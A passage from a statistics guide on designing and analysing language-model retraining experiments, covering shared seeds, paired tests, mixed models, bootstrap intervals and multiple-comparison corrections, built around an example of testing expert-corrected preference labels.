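| 1.5B | 0.46 | 0.60 | 2.1, 2.4, 2.1 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 7B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 2.3, 2.4, 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.8 |

The paper reports neither correlation. Both are the author's back-calculations from rounded figures for three seeds, and three pairs are very weak evidence. If the seeds had no shared effect, three pairs would still show a correlation of 0.8 or more about 20% of the time, and 0.98 or more about 6% of the time.

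If we take the correlations at face value, pairing noticeably narrows the 95% intervals for the gain. At 1.5B, the interval is 1.8 to 2.6 points with pairing and 1.0 to 3.4 if the runs are treated as independent. At 7B, it is 1.5 to 2.9 with pairing and 1.2 to 3.2 without.

The two methods are also very similar, since the added term typically changed the weights at each step only 15% to 18% as much as GRPO itself did. Replacing a reward model's training labels may be a much bigger change, so these values are better read as what pairing can achieve in a favourable case.

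### Small differences that grow

There is good reason to doubt that seeds have stable effects. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so a small early difference can grow until two runs have little in common.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier with a separate seed for each source of randomness and varied one source at a time, with 100 runs for each. Varying any single source gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 points, and varying all of them gave 0.26. They then fixed every seed and changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. Two runs that differed only in this way had accuracies of 41% and 31% after three passes through the data. The gap had almost closed by the end of training, but over many runs the tiny change produced nearly as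 much variation as all the other sources combined. A small language model behaved the same way.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that how much variance is removed by fixing everything except the initial weights depends on the length of training. With 64 passes through the data, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for varying everything. With four passes, it gave 26% less variance than varying everything. Jordan also multiplied a single weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, barely less than the 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

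Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report a similar result for language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when they varied both the initial weights and the data order, 0.0076 when they varied only the weights, and 0.0072 when they varied only the order.

Results from image generation are quite different. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained several hundred image generators and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a large set of generated images is from a set of real ones. In one experiment, they trained the same model 24 times with every seed fixed. The runs differed only in rounding, because several processors add numbers in a varying order. The final weights were typically 5% to 6% apart, so the networks were different. Yet their FID scores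 had a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied.

Higuchi and colleagues' speech models, described earlier, also varied much less between identical runs than between seeds. Rounding errors evidently don't always cause score differences as large as those between seeds, even when they change the weights.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the scores measure. In Jordan's long training runs, nearly all the variation in accuracy came from which test images each network got wrong. The variance of the networks' accuracy on unlimited new images was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set. A tiny change could therefore reproduce the full spread in test accuracy by reshuffling individual errors, without making the network better or worse overall. The developer's test is long enough to average out most of this item-by-item variation, so σ in the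 example reflects real differences between assistants. The classifier experiments mostly don't show whether a tiny change could alter those differences as easily.

### Why these results do not give ρ

The single-source experiments imply correlations only between runs of the same recipe. If fixing some sources of randomness lowers the variance from σ² to v, two runs that share those sources and differ in the rest have a correlation of 1 − v/σ². The table applies this formula to the published figures.

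| Study | What the runs share | What differs | Implied correlation, same recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 64 passes | Data order, random image changes | Initial weights | 0.02 |
| Jordan, 4 passes | Data order, random image changes | Initial weights | 0.26 |
| Kim and colleagues | Data order | Initial weights | 0.14 |
| Kim and colleagues | Initial weights | Data order | 0.23 |
| Dufour and colleagues | Initial weights, data order | Noise added during training | 0.41 |
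| Dufour and colleagues | Data order, training noise | Initial weights | 0.55 |
| Dufour and colleagues | Initial weights, training noise | Data order | 0.75 |
| Dufour and colleagues | Every seed | Rounding only | 0.99 |

The values for the 300M language models are especially uncertain. With five runs per setting, the ratio of two standard deviations could be off by a factor of three in either direction, so data order could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

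Low values in the table don't rule out a high ρ in a paired experiment, which, unlike every row, shares all the seeds and changes the recipe. A seed's effect can depend on the combination of initial weights and data order. Changing either one destroys such an effect, but a paired design keeps both the same. Dufour and colleagues found strong effects of this kind when they trained ten sets of initial weights with each of 15 combinations of data order and training noise. The rankings of the initial weights had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.36 across the combinations, and the best set overall came first in just 5 of the 15.

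The value of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a high ρ either, because rounding errors are tiny and have no direction, whereas new labels push the training in a different direction at every step where they apply. The one-weight experiments are the closest evidence that ρ could be low. If slightly changing one weight makes two runs of the same recipe almost unrelated, two runs with different labels are unlikely to be much correlated. However, those experiments involved long training from random weights, while the developer fine-tunes a finished model, usually for a few passes at most.

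ρ is probably higher when the conditions differ in few labels, training is short, and all runs start from the same capable checkpoint. It could also vary across pairs of conditions and across outcomes, as it did in Sharma's simulations. The 0.6 in the example is a moderate assumption, and no published work yet shows that a real label experiment would reach it.

### Keeping the data in the same order

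Setting the same seed in every condition is often not enough to share the randomness. Many training programs draw all their random numbers from one generator. If one condition draws a single extra number, perhaps because its dataset has one more example, every later draw will differ from those in the other conditions.

The remedy is to give each source of randomness its own random stream, as Jordan did and as Summers and Dinneen did. The developer numbers each run and derives the seed of each stream from that number and the name of the source. Run 3 then has separate seeds for drawing comparisons, the reward model's initial weights, its data order, the adapter, the prompt order and the sampled responses. An extra draw from one stream can't change the others. The seeds still vary between the runs of a condition, so the developer keeps the benefit that Bouthillier and colleagues measured from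 randomising many sources.

Shuffling needs particular care. The usual method shuffles row numbers, so two datasets come out in the same order only if they have the same length and the same rows in the same places. A sturdier method gives every comparison a permanent identifier:

1. Combine the data-order seed, the number of the current pass through the data and the comparison's identifier, and put them through a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
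2. Sort the comparisons by that number.
3. Attach the labels of the condition only after sorting.

Relabelling then can't affect the order. Each run's comparisons can be chosen the same way, by taking those with the lowest numbers from the whole pool. Preference datasets often store the preferred answer first and the rejected one second, so correcting a label swaps the two texts. An identifier computed from the stored text would then change, moving the comparison to another place in the order. The identifier should therefore come from the original pool, before anyone corrects a label. Runs on the re-collected labels can use the same order, as long as the ordinary raters judge the same pool of comparisons.

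Experts may also throw out comparisons, for example because both answers are wrong. Under hash sorting, the remaining comparisons keep their relative order, but everything after a gap moves forward and lands in different batches. There are several ways to handle this:

- Leave the comparison in its place and give it zero weight. The batches stay aligned, though some contain fewer useful examples.
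- Fill the gap with a reserve comparison. The batches stay full, but this condition sees an example that the others don't.
- Remove the comparison from every condition. The data match exactly, but the result then covers only comparisons that experts consider answerable.

The choice should depend on what effect the experiment is meant to estimate. If the developer would discard such comparisons in practice, removing them is part of the effect of expert correction, and removing them from the baseline too would hide that part. The simplest choice is then to give them zero weight in the corrected condition only. The developer also has to decide whether to average the loss over the remaining examples or over the original batch size, since dividing by the original batch size makes the affected steps smaller.

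The short trial runs suggested earlier for checking seeds can also catch most mistakes here. Two conditions with the same seed should have the same identifiers in each batch, and nearly identical losses if both temporarily use the original labels. If the losses don't match, something other than the labels differs between the conditions.

### Branching from a checkpoint and sampling responses

Conditions can also share whole stages of training. In the example, every run starts from the same released checkpoint. A team that repeats supervised fine-tuning for each run could instead do it once per seed and start all three conditions from the result. With eight seeds, that takes eight fine-tuning runs instead of 24, and the effects of each checkpoint's quirks largely cancel when conditions are compared within a seed. This avoids the earlier problem with one reward model per condition, because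 each seed has its own checkpoint and the spread between seeds still includes variation from fine-tuning. If training continues in the same stage, the saved checkpoint should include the optimiser's state.

Branching later in a stage saves more compute, but it doesn't remove much variation unless the branch comes very late. Summers and Dinneen trained their classifiers identically for a number of passes before letting the randomness differ. When they branched after 50 of the 500 passes, the final spread was still nearly as large as when the runs differed from the start, and it shrank only gradually as they moved the branch later. Late branching also changes what the experiment measures. Labels that apply only to the last tenth of training will probably have a smaller effect than labels that apply throughout, so the developer would get a more precise estimate of an effect that interests them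 less.

The reward models can't be shared, since the labels affect them directly, but they can start from the same initial weights and train on the same comparisons in the same order. Policy training is harder to match because the assistant learns from its own responses. The developer can still keep the prompt order the same across conditions, and can derive the random numbers for each response from the run number, the training step and the prompt's identifier.

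An adapter usually starts out with no effect on the model's output, so the first responses should be the same in every condition, apart from rounding. The reward models then score them differently, and the assistants begin to diverge. From that point on, the same random numbers can select different words, and one different word changes the rest of the response. (A study of random rewards, covered in the section on testing several interventions, shares the sampled responses themselves.)

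DPO avoids this problem because the model trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so everything except the labels can stay matched throughout training. That might make ρ higher for DPO, but sampling doesn't rule out a high correlation. GRPO and VEPO both learn from sampled responses, and the scores from Fu, Lin and colleagues still moved together across their three seeds.

### When pairing fails

A common mistake is to consider the randomness controlled after running every condition once with the same seed, which produces only one pair. In the example, a single paired difference has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so labels with no effect would still produce a gap of at least 5 points in either direction about 16% of the time. One run per condition also gives no estimate of the spread, with or without a shared seed.

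Pairing makes the difference between conditions more variable if ρ is negative, as Sharma notes. A negative ρ could arise in a label experiment. Each run draws its own comparisons, and some draws will contain more mislabelled ones than others. From such a draw, the assistant learns to agree with more false claims if the labels are the original ones, and to reject them if the labels are corrected. The draw therefore pushes the two endorsement rates apart, and if this effect is stronger than that of everything else the two runs share, ρ falls below zero. At ρ = −0.3, the standard deviation of a difference rises to 6.4 points. The developer could reduce the effect by drawing the same number of originally mislabelled comparisons in every run, since the experts' corrections identify them.

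If the conditions shared seeds, the analysis has to be paired whatever the value of ρ. An ordinary two-sample test would understate the uncertainty when ρ is negative, giving too many false positives, and overstate it when ρ is positive, which reduces power. With eight shared seeds and a ρ of 0.6, the two-sample test would have a false positive rate below 1% but only about 70% power, compared with 92% for the paired test.

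The opposite error is to pair runs that never shared any randomness, for instance by matching the first run of one condition with the first run of another. The test is still valid, but it loses degrees of freedom with no benefit, which typically makes the confidence interval about 10% wider with eight runs per condition and 55% wider with three. Matching runs after seeing their scores is much worse. If the developer pairs the highest score in one condition with the highest in the other, and so on down, the differences will look consistent even if the runs shared no seeds, and the test will produce false positives. The developer should therefore write the seed list and the decision to analyse the runs in pairs into the plan before training starts.

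## Analysing the results with seed as a random effect

Suppose the developer has finished all 24 runs, with eight seeds shared by the three conditions, and has tested every assistant on the same 2,000 false-claim prompts. The results file contains 48,000 answers. How much evidence they provide depends on whether the developer is asking about these 24 assistants or about the training recipes that produced them.

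### These seeds or the recipe

The developer chose the three sets of labels deliberately and wants to know the effect of each, so condition is a fixed effect. Seed is a random effect because no particular seed is of interest, and next month's assistant will be trained with a different one. The analysis treats the eight seeds as a sample from all the seeds the developer could have used, so differences between seeds count as uncertainty about the recipe.

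If the developer treated every seed's result as fixed, the analysis would test only whether expert correction lowered the endorsement rate in these eight pairs of assistants.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact (one trained model) and the procedure that produced it. They pre-trained the language model BERT with 25 different seeds, and the resulting models scored from about 0.1 to 0.7 on one measure of gender bias. A researcher who studied only one of these models could have correctly reported either slight or strong bias in that model.

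### The mixed model

A mixed model contains both fixed and random effects. Let Y(c, s, i) be 100 if the assistant trained with labels c and seed s endorses the claim in prompt i, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Y(c, s, i) = μ + α(c) + u(s) + v(c, s) + b(i) + w(i, s) + e(c, s, i)

| Term | Name | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ + α(c) | Condition (fixed) | Average endorsement rate with labels c, over all possible seeds |
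| u(s) | Seed | How far seed s moves the rate under every set of labels (variance 9.6) |
| v(c, s) | Condition by seed | How far seed s moves the rate under labels c only (variance 6.4) |
| b(i) | Test item | How tempting prompt i is for every assistant |
| w(i, s) | Item by seed | A quirk on prompt i that all the assistants from seed s share |
| e(c, s, i) | Residual | Everything else, including chance in the sampled answer |

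The variances of u and v are the shared and unshared parts of σ² from the previous section. The condition-by-seed term also includes variation that the seed doesn't control, such as from rounding on the hardware.

When the developer compares two conditions on the same seeds and prompts, u, b and w cancel. With n seeds and N prompts, the estimated effect has variance

[2 × Var(v) + 2 × Var(e)/N] / n

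More prompts shrink only the part that contains Var(e).

### Counting answers as replicates

Pseudoreplication, which the first section illustrated with mice, means ignoring u and v and treating every answer as independent. The design effect measures the damage. Take m answers from each of k runs, let V be the variance of a single answer, and let r be the correlation between two answers from the same run. The average of all the answers has variance

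(V / km) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

At an endorsement rate of 30%, V is 2,100 squared points. Differences between runs account for 16 of those, so r is 16/2,100, or 0.0076. Two answers from the same assistant are almost unrelated, yet the design effect becomes large because m is large. The last two columns below give the standard error of one condition's average over eight runs. (The table treats each run's prompts as a separate draw, to keep the formula simple.)

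| Prompts per run | Design effect | Independent answers a run is worth | Standard error, counting answers | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 57 | 1.62 points | 2.15 points |
| 500 | 4.8 | 104 | 0.72 points | 1.59 points |
| 2,000 | 16.2 | 123 | 0.36 points | 1.46 points |
| 50,000 | 382 | 131 | 0.07 points | 1.42 points |

A run never provides more information than 1/r, or 131, independent answers, however long the test is. Sharing seeds between conditions removes u from the comparison but leaves v. If the developer compared the 16,000 answers from one condition with the 16,000 from another and treated them all as independent, the difference would be statistically significant about 45% of the time even if the labels had no effect.

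*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a false lead of this kind. With one seed, the number of errors on 1,000 test items fell from 49 to 35 as the training set grew. For the step from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples, the 95% interval for the change in errors, calculated from the test items, excluded zero. With fresh seeds, the average number of errors was between 39.7 and 40.7 at every training set size.

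*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares item-level and seed-level intervals on one set of fine-tuned models. On a score for overlap with a reference text, item-level comparisons separated the weakest small model from the other two, and an 8B model from a 3B one, but seed-level intervals separated none of them.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one set of measurements had 670 rows from 52 prompts. For another measurement, treating the rows as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

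Runs that share a seed can form clusters too. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save their conclusions in a memory store and reread them later. It ran five language models on each of nine seeds, where the seed determined the topic and the false fact planted in the store. Results from the same seed had a correlation of 0.69, which gives a design effect of about 3.75, so the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent runs. Seed had seemed to explain only 2% of the variance in the first three seeds, but it explained 69% across all nine.

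That correction applies to averages pooled over the models. Chen and colleagues, using 44 seeds, measured design effects of only 1.14 to 1.47 for comparisons of two treatments on the same seeds. The design effect would be larger if the developer reported one average over all 24 runs. With three runs per seed and ρ at 0.6, it is 2.2, so the 24 runs give about as much information as 11 independent runs.

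### The credit-assignment study

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can change a study's apparent sensitivity. An agent that takes dozens of steps to finish a task usually gets feedback only on whether it succeeded, and credit-assignment methods estimate which steps deserve the reward. Zhang trained agents under seven credit rules, with the same three seeds for each, and tested every agent on 128 simulated household tasks.

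| Unit of analysis | Sample | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, one seed | 128 pairs | About 11.8 points |
| Tasks, three seeds pooled | 384 pairs | About 7.0 points |
| Runs, paired by seed | 3 pairs | 7.8 to 36.4 points, depending on the comparison |

The pooled figure would make the experiment look able to detect moderate effects. Zhang calls this figure optimistic and bases the main tests on the runs. All six tests were inconclusive. Even the range of 7.8 to 36.4 points assumes one-sided tests and no correction for six comparisons. At the strictest corrected threshold, the range becomes 19.3 to 89.7 points.

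Agents that learned only from final outcomes succeeded on 43.8%, 44.5% and 43.8% of tasks, while agents whose steps a language model judged succeeded on 35.9%, 53.1% and 44.5%. The averages differ by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −19.9 to 20.9. The most favourable figure, 7.8 points, comes from a comparison whose three differences happened to be close together.

One run succeeded on only 9.4% of tasks because the environment rejected most of its actions for a formatting error. Zhang's plan contained no rule for excluding runs, so the run stayed in the main analysis. Excluding it would have changed the estimated effect of that credit rule from −7.3 points to +1.6.

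### The grid-world study

Zhang's three seeds were too few to show where the variation came from. *Memory or a Clock?* estimates the variation from each source separately, using small agents that must find and pick up a red ball on a seven-by-seven grid within 32 steps. The study trained an LSTM, which carries information from step to step, and an MLP, which has no memory, on the same 30 seeds, giving 60 runs. It scored each final agent on 64 test maps, then replayed every agent three more times on the same maps with new random draws of its actions.

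The mixed model for one architecture has terms for seed, map, seed-by-map interaction and evaluation noise. The replays measure the noise, because the results of two replays of one agent on one map can differ only because of the sampled actions. For the MLP, the variance estimates, in squared percentage points, were as follows.

| Source | Variance for one play of one map | Contribution to differences between runs' scores on 64 maps |
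|---|---|---|
| Seed | 32 | 32 |
| Map | 911 | 0, because every run plays the same maps |
| Seed by map | 184 | 2.9 |
| Evaluation noise | 1,313 | 20.5 |

Evaluation noise makes up 37% of the variance between the MLP's scores, 16% of the variance between the LSTM's, and 25% of the variance in the paired difference between them. The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of maps and the MLP on 58.9%, with a 95% interval for the gap of 20.8 to 29.5 points. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one.

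The study also looked at two summaries of the learning curve, which plots success during training. One was the area under the curve, and the other was a yes/no measure of whether the agent had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate had stayed above a threshold for two successive checks. The table gives the number of paired seeds needed for 80% power.

| Outcome | Share of noise in the paired gap | Seeds for a 10-point gap | Same, with three evaluations per run | Seeds for a 5-point gap |
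|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 25% | 11 | 9 | 43 |
| Area under the learning curve | 19% | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Yes/no verdict | 76% | 93 | 46 | 369 |

The verdict requires about a hundred seeds because a small change in score can move a run across the threshold. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Extra evaluations halve the number of seeds needed for the verdict but barely reduce the number needed for final success, where most of the variance comes from training.

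These figures use the normal approximation. Correcting for the fact that the spread is estimated raises the requirement for final success from 11 seeds to about 13. The area under the curve also looks better in the table than it was in practice, because the architectures differed by only 5.8 points on that measure, compared with 25.1 on final success. To detect those gaps, the same formula gives six or seven seeds using area and two using final success.

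Sharing seeds gained almost nothing here. The two networks' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, and the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 12, which implies that scores from the same seed were almost uncorrelated. The networks have different numbers of weights, so a shared seed gives them little in common, whereas the developer's conditions are much more alike.

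In a second set of runs, a memory-free network the same size as the LSTM came within 3.3 points of it when given the current time step as an input. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing how much time was left, which measuring the gap precisely had not shown.

### A paired t-test on run averages

The developer can estimate the effect of the labels without fitting the whole mixed model. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends summarising each independent run as one number and then analysing those numbers. The table shows invented endorsement rates for two of the developer's conditions.

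| Seed | Original labels | Expert-corrected labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 27 | −6 |
| 2 | 26 | 23 | −3 |
| 3 | 35 | 28 | −7 |
| 4 | 28 | 27 | −1 |
| 5 | 31 | 21 | −10 |
| 6 | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| 7 | 34 | 32 | −2 |
| 8 | 29 | 20 | −9 |
| Average | 30 | 25 | −5 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 3.46 points, so the standard error of their mean is 3.46/√8, or 1.22 points. That gives a t value of −4.08 with 7 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.005 and a 95% confidence interval from −7.9 to −2.1 points.

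In a mixed model of the same 16 averages, the effect of condition is again the average difference. The test divides the variation between conditions by the condition-by-seed variation:

F = 100 / 6 = 16.7 = (−4.08)²

The 6 is half the variance of the differences, and F has 1 and 7 degrees of freedom, so the p-value is the same as in the paired t-test. Using all 32,000 answers wouldn't change it. Every run answers every prompt once, so each run's average keeps all the information about the condition effect. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* describes this equivalence for clusters of equal size, using a paired t-test when each cluster contains both conditions.

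Treating all the answers as independent would give an interval from −6.0 to −4.0, about a third as wide. Both analyses find an effect here, but only the wider interval shows how uncertain the size of the effect is.

### The exact sign-flip test

The t-test assumes that the differences are roughly normal, which eight values can't confirm. A sign-flip test avoids that assumption. If the labels had no effect, the names of the two conditions within each seed would be interchangeable, and swapping them reverses the sign of that seed's difference. The test works as follows:

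1. Calculate the average of the n observed differences.
2. Go through all 2ⁿ ways of giving those differences a plus or minus sign, and calculate the average for each.
3. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The example has 2⁸, or 256, patterns. All eight differences are negative, so only the observed pattern and its mirror image give an average 5 points from zero, and the p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. If the difference for seed 4 had been +1 point instead of −1, the p-value would have been 4/256, or 0.016. An ordinary sign test, which counts directions and ignores sizes, would have given 0.07 in that case.

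With n pairs of runs, one pair per seed, the lowest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ. This is 0.25 with three seeds, 0.06 with five and 0.03 with six, so the developer needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. In *Memory or a Clock?*, comparisons on ten seeds gave p = 0.002 for gaps of both 17.5 and 34.1 points, because all ten seeds agreed in each comparison and 0.002 is the lowest value ten seeds can give.

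*LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models that play competitive games, applies the sign test to training seeds. The experiment used four versions of a model, each trained with the same three seeds, and 720 evaluation games. In one comparison, two versions differed on ten games, all in the same direction, which gives p = 0.002 with games as units. All ten games came from a single seed and the other two seeds showed no difference, so the p-value is 1 with seeds as units.

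### When the full model is worth fitting

*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* disagrees with *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling* and advises against averaging before the analysis, because averaging discards information and can reduce power. The disagreement largely disappears when every run is tested on the same prompts and every seed has a run in each condition. When either condition isn't met, the mixed model has advantages.

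Some seeds may have only a baseline run, either because the expert-corrected run was lost for a reason unrelated to its labels or because the pilot left extra baseline runs. A paired t-test drops these seeds. The mixed model still uses their runs to estimate the baseline average, but gives them less weight than a complete pair.

The model can also combine information from several conditions. With all three sets of labels on eight seeds, it has 14 degrees of freedom for estimating the condition-by-seed variance, compared with 7 for a single pair of conditions. That lowers the cut-off for t from 2.36 to 2.14 and makes intervals about 9% narrower on average. Combining conditions this way assumes that the differences vary equally for every pair of conditions. If expert correction made runs much more consistent, separate paired tests would be safer.

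Generalising to new prompts requires a term for how the effect varies across prompts, which the equation above leaves in the residual. Correction may work much better on some prompts than on others, and a new set of prompts would then give a different average effect. Suppose also that the effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 2,000 prompts, this adds 20²/2,000, or 0.2 squared points, to the variance of 1.6 from eight seeds. With 64 prompts, it would add 6.3, far more than the seeds contribute.

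The grid-world agents faced this problem because there were only 64 test maps. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for those maps and 178 for maps in general. For the MLP's own success rate, the choice of maps alone leaves an uncertainty of about 7 points in either direction, however many seeds there are. (The section on dividing compute covers how many prompts to use.)

Because the answers are yes or no, many analysts would fit a logistic mixed model, which describes the log odds of an endorsement. The developer would have to convert its result into percentage points to compare it with the 5-point threshold. Using a logistic model does not compensate for having too few seeds.

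### Fitting the model with few seeds

In small experiments, a mixed model can wrongly estimate the seed variance as zero. The software estimates this variance from how much the seeds' averages differ, after allowing for the disagreement between conditions within each seed. If the averages happen to differ by less than that allowance, the software reports zero and usually warns of a "singular fit". In a two-condition version of the example, this would happen about 20% of the time with three seeds, 10% with five and 4% with eight, even though seed accounts for 60% of the variance between runs.

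*Fixed or random?* found that variance estimates become reasonably stable from about five levels, which here means five seeds. With fewer, they were biased towards zero, but the average false positive rate for the main effect remained acceptable. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects when I have fewer than five levels of a grouping factor in a mixed-effects model?* also found that main effect estimates were fairly robust, while variance estimates could be biased. A developer with three seeds can therefore report the average effect with a suitably wide interval, but shouldn't report the seed variance as a finding.

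*Fixed or random?* reports that switching to fixed effects after a singular fit made its tests more conservative. With balanced run averages, the paired t-test is already equivalent to treating seed as a fixed effect, because it subtracts each seed's effect without estimating how much seeds vary in general.

The degrees of freedom also need checking, because some programs compare the t value with the normal cut-off of 1.96. This raises the false positive rate from 5% to 9% with eight pairs and to 19% with three. The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections estimate the right degrees of freedom, and in the balanced two-condition case both give n − 1 for n pairs.

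The most dangerous mistake is to drop the condition-by-seed term, which statistical software calls a random slope, when the model fails to converge. This failure is common because a flexible version of the term for three conditions requires estimating three variances and three correlations from eight seeds. If a model of individual answers keeps only a general effect for each seed, it measures the uncertainty of the condition effect from the residual alone, which amounts to pseudoreplication. The false positive rate in the example would again be close to 45%, even though the model contains a random effect for seed. If the full model does not converge, the developer should go back to run averages.

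Another response is to fit the model with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before the experiment. Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022), in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling*, argue that these methods largely avoid singular fits. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic grading, refitted its largest model this way to avoid overconfidence from variances estimated at the edge of their range.

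The drawback of using a prior is that it strongly influences the result when there are few seeds. If three differences have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the t-test's interval extends 8.9 points on either side of the average. A prior that firmly fixed the standard deviation at 3.6 would reduce this to 4.1 points, but the extra precision would come from the prior, not the runs. A prior based on the pilot is defensible if the developer writes it down before the main experiment and also reports the result under a wider prior.

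### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues offer a way to account for seeds and test items together without specifying a mixed model. Their Multi-Bootstrap resamples both:

1. Draw n seeds at random from the n observed ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw N test items from the N observed ones in the same way.
3. Calculate each condition's average over the drawn seeds and items, and take the difference.
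4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the differences gives an interval. For a predicted reduction, the one-sided p-value is the share of differences that point to an increase.

When two conditions share seeds, each repetition uses the same drawn seeds and items for both, which preserves the correlation between the conditions. When they don't share seeds, each repetition uses the same items for both but draws seeds separately for each condition. If one upstream model has several downstream models, the method first averages over them.

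The MultiBERTs paper tested a method for reducing gender bias that swaps gendered pronouns in the training text. It continued training each of the 25 models on the altered text, so each resulting model could be paired with its original version. The bias score fell by 0.162, with p = 0.001. The paper then trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start and made an unpaired comparison between these and the models that had received it only at the end.

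| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value for the further reduction in bias |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Test items only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have turned an uncertain result into a highly significant one. This measure had only 60 test items, one per occupation, so the choice of items mattered a great deal.

Ignoring variation between seeds can also mislead. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) used five training seeds and resampled both seeds and human participants. Averaging over the seeds first would have made its intervals about a fifth narrower. In one comparison, the estimate was 0.0037, and the paper reports no effect. The interval ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075 when seeds were averaged and from −0.0031 to 0.0128 when they were resampled.

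The Multi-Bootstrap's guarantee applies when there are many seeds and many items. With few seeds, its intervals are too narrow, like those of the ordinary bootstrap. For eight pairs the interval would be roughly 22% too narrow, which raises the false positive rate to about 11%, while for 25 pairs it would be only 7% too narrow. The developer should therefore take the interval from the paired t-test and check it with the sign-flip test. Comparing the Multi-Bootstrap's results with and without resampling the prompts can still show whether the choice of prompts adds much uncertainty.

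## Testing several interventions against one baseline

The paired analysis of expert-corrected labels used only part of the developer's data. The developer also has eight runs with the re-collected labels, and every run has several checkpoints to score and secondary outcomes, such as how often the assistant rejects true claims. Each extra test increases the chance of at least one false positive.

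### How false positives accumulate

If m independent tests each have a false positive rate of α and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)^m

If no intervention has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at α = 5% is about 10% for two tests and 40% for ten. A developer who compares two interventions with the baseline on four outcomes at three checkpoints runs 24 tests. If these tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%, and the average number would be 1.2.

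Tests in a retraining experiment are usually correlated, because neighbouring checkpoints come from the same run and every intervention is compared with the same baseline runs. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive but leaves the average number at 1.2, so false positives tend to come in groups. If two interventions have no effect and share a baseline of the same size, their differences from it have a correlation of 0.5. Compared with independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 9.8% to 9.1%, but the chance of two rises from 0.25% to 0.9%. If the baseline runs happen to have high endorsement rates, every intervention looks like an improvement.

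Sigaud, in *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, describes testing for a difference at every evaluation step during training, and recommends a correction when there are more than two algorithms. The developer can avoid the first source of extra tests by naming the final checkpoint in the plan. (Adding runs after looking at interim results is a separate problem, covered later.)

### Defining the family

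A family of comparisons is the set of tests over which the developer wants to limit the chance of any false positive. The developer has to define both the family and the primary outcome before the runs. One practical way to define the family is to write down each claim the experiment might support, then list the tests that could lead the developer to make it. With one primary outcome and one checkpoint, the 24 tests shrink to two, one comparing expert-corrected labels with the original labels and the other comparing re-collected labels with the original labels.

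Researchers disagree about whether even these two need a correction. Howard, Brown and Todd, in *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials*, report that published opinion is divided on clinical trials in which several treatments share a control group. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that adjustment isn't always necessary. The usual argument against it is that separate trials of two unrelated drugs would need no correction, so combining them to use fewer control patients shouldn't require one either.

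That argument is weaker for the developer. Both interventions are meant to fix the same labels, and the developer will probably adopt whichever one works. A false positive on either would lead the developer to pay for new labels that don't help. The two tests therefore belong in one family.

It is harder to decide whether to correct for multiple comparisons across secondary outcomes. With ten such outcomes, one will often move by chance, but stricter thresholds miss more real effects, and for some outcomes a miss is the worse error. For example, the developer needs to know if label correction makes the assistant reject true claims. Requiring stronger evidence of that harm because the plan also included nine other outcomes would make the intervention look safer than it is.

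A reasonable compromise is to correct the primary family strictly and report every secondary outcome with an uncorrected interval, labelled as exploratory. If the developer wants to make a firm claim about a group of secondary outcomes, that group can be corrected as its own family. No correction is needed when the claim requires every test to succeed. For example, if the developer will adopt the new labels only after showing both a fall in false endorsements and no important rise in rejected true claims, a false positive on one test leads to adoption only if the other test also succeeds.

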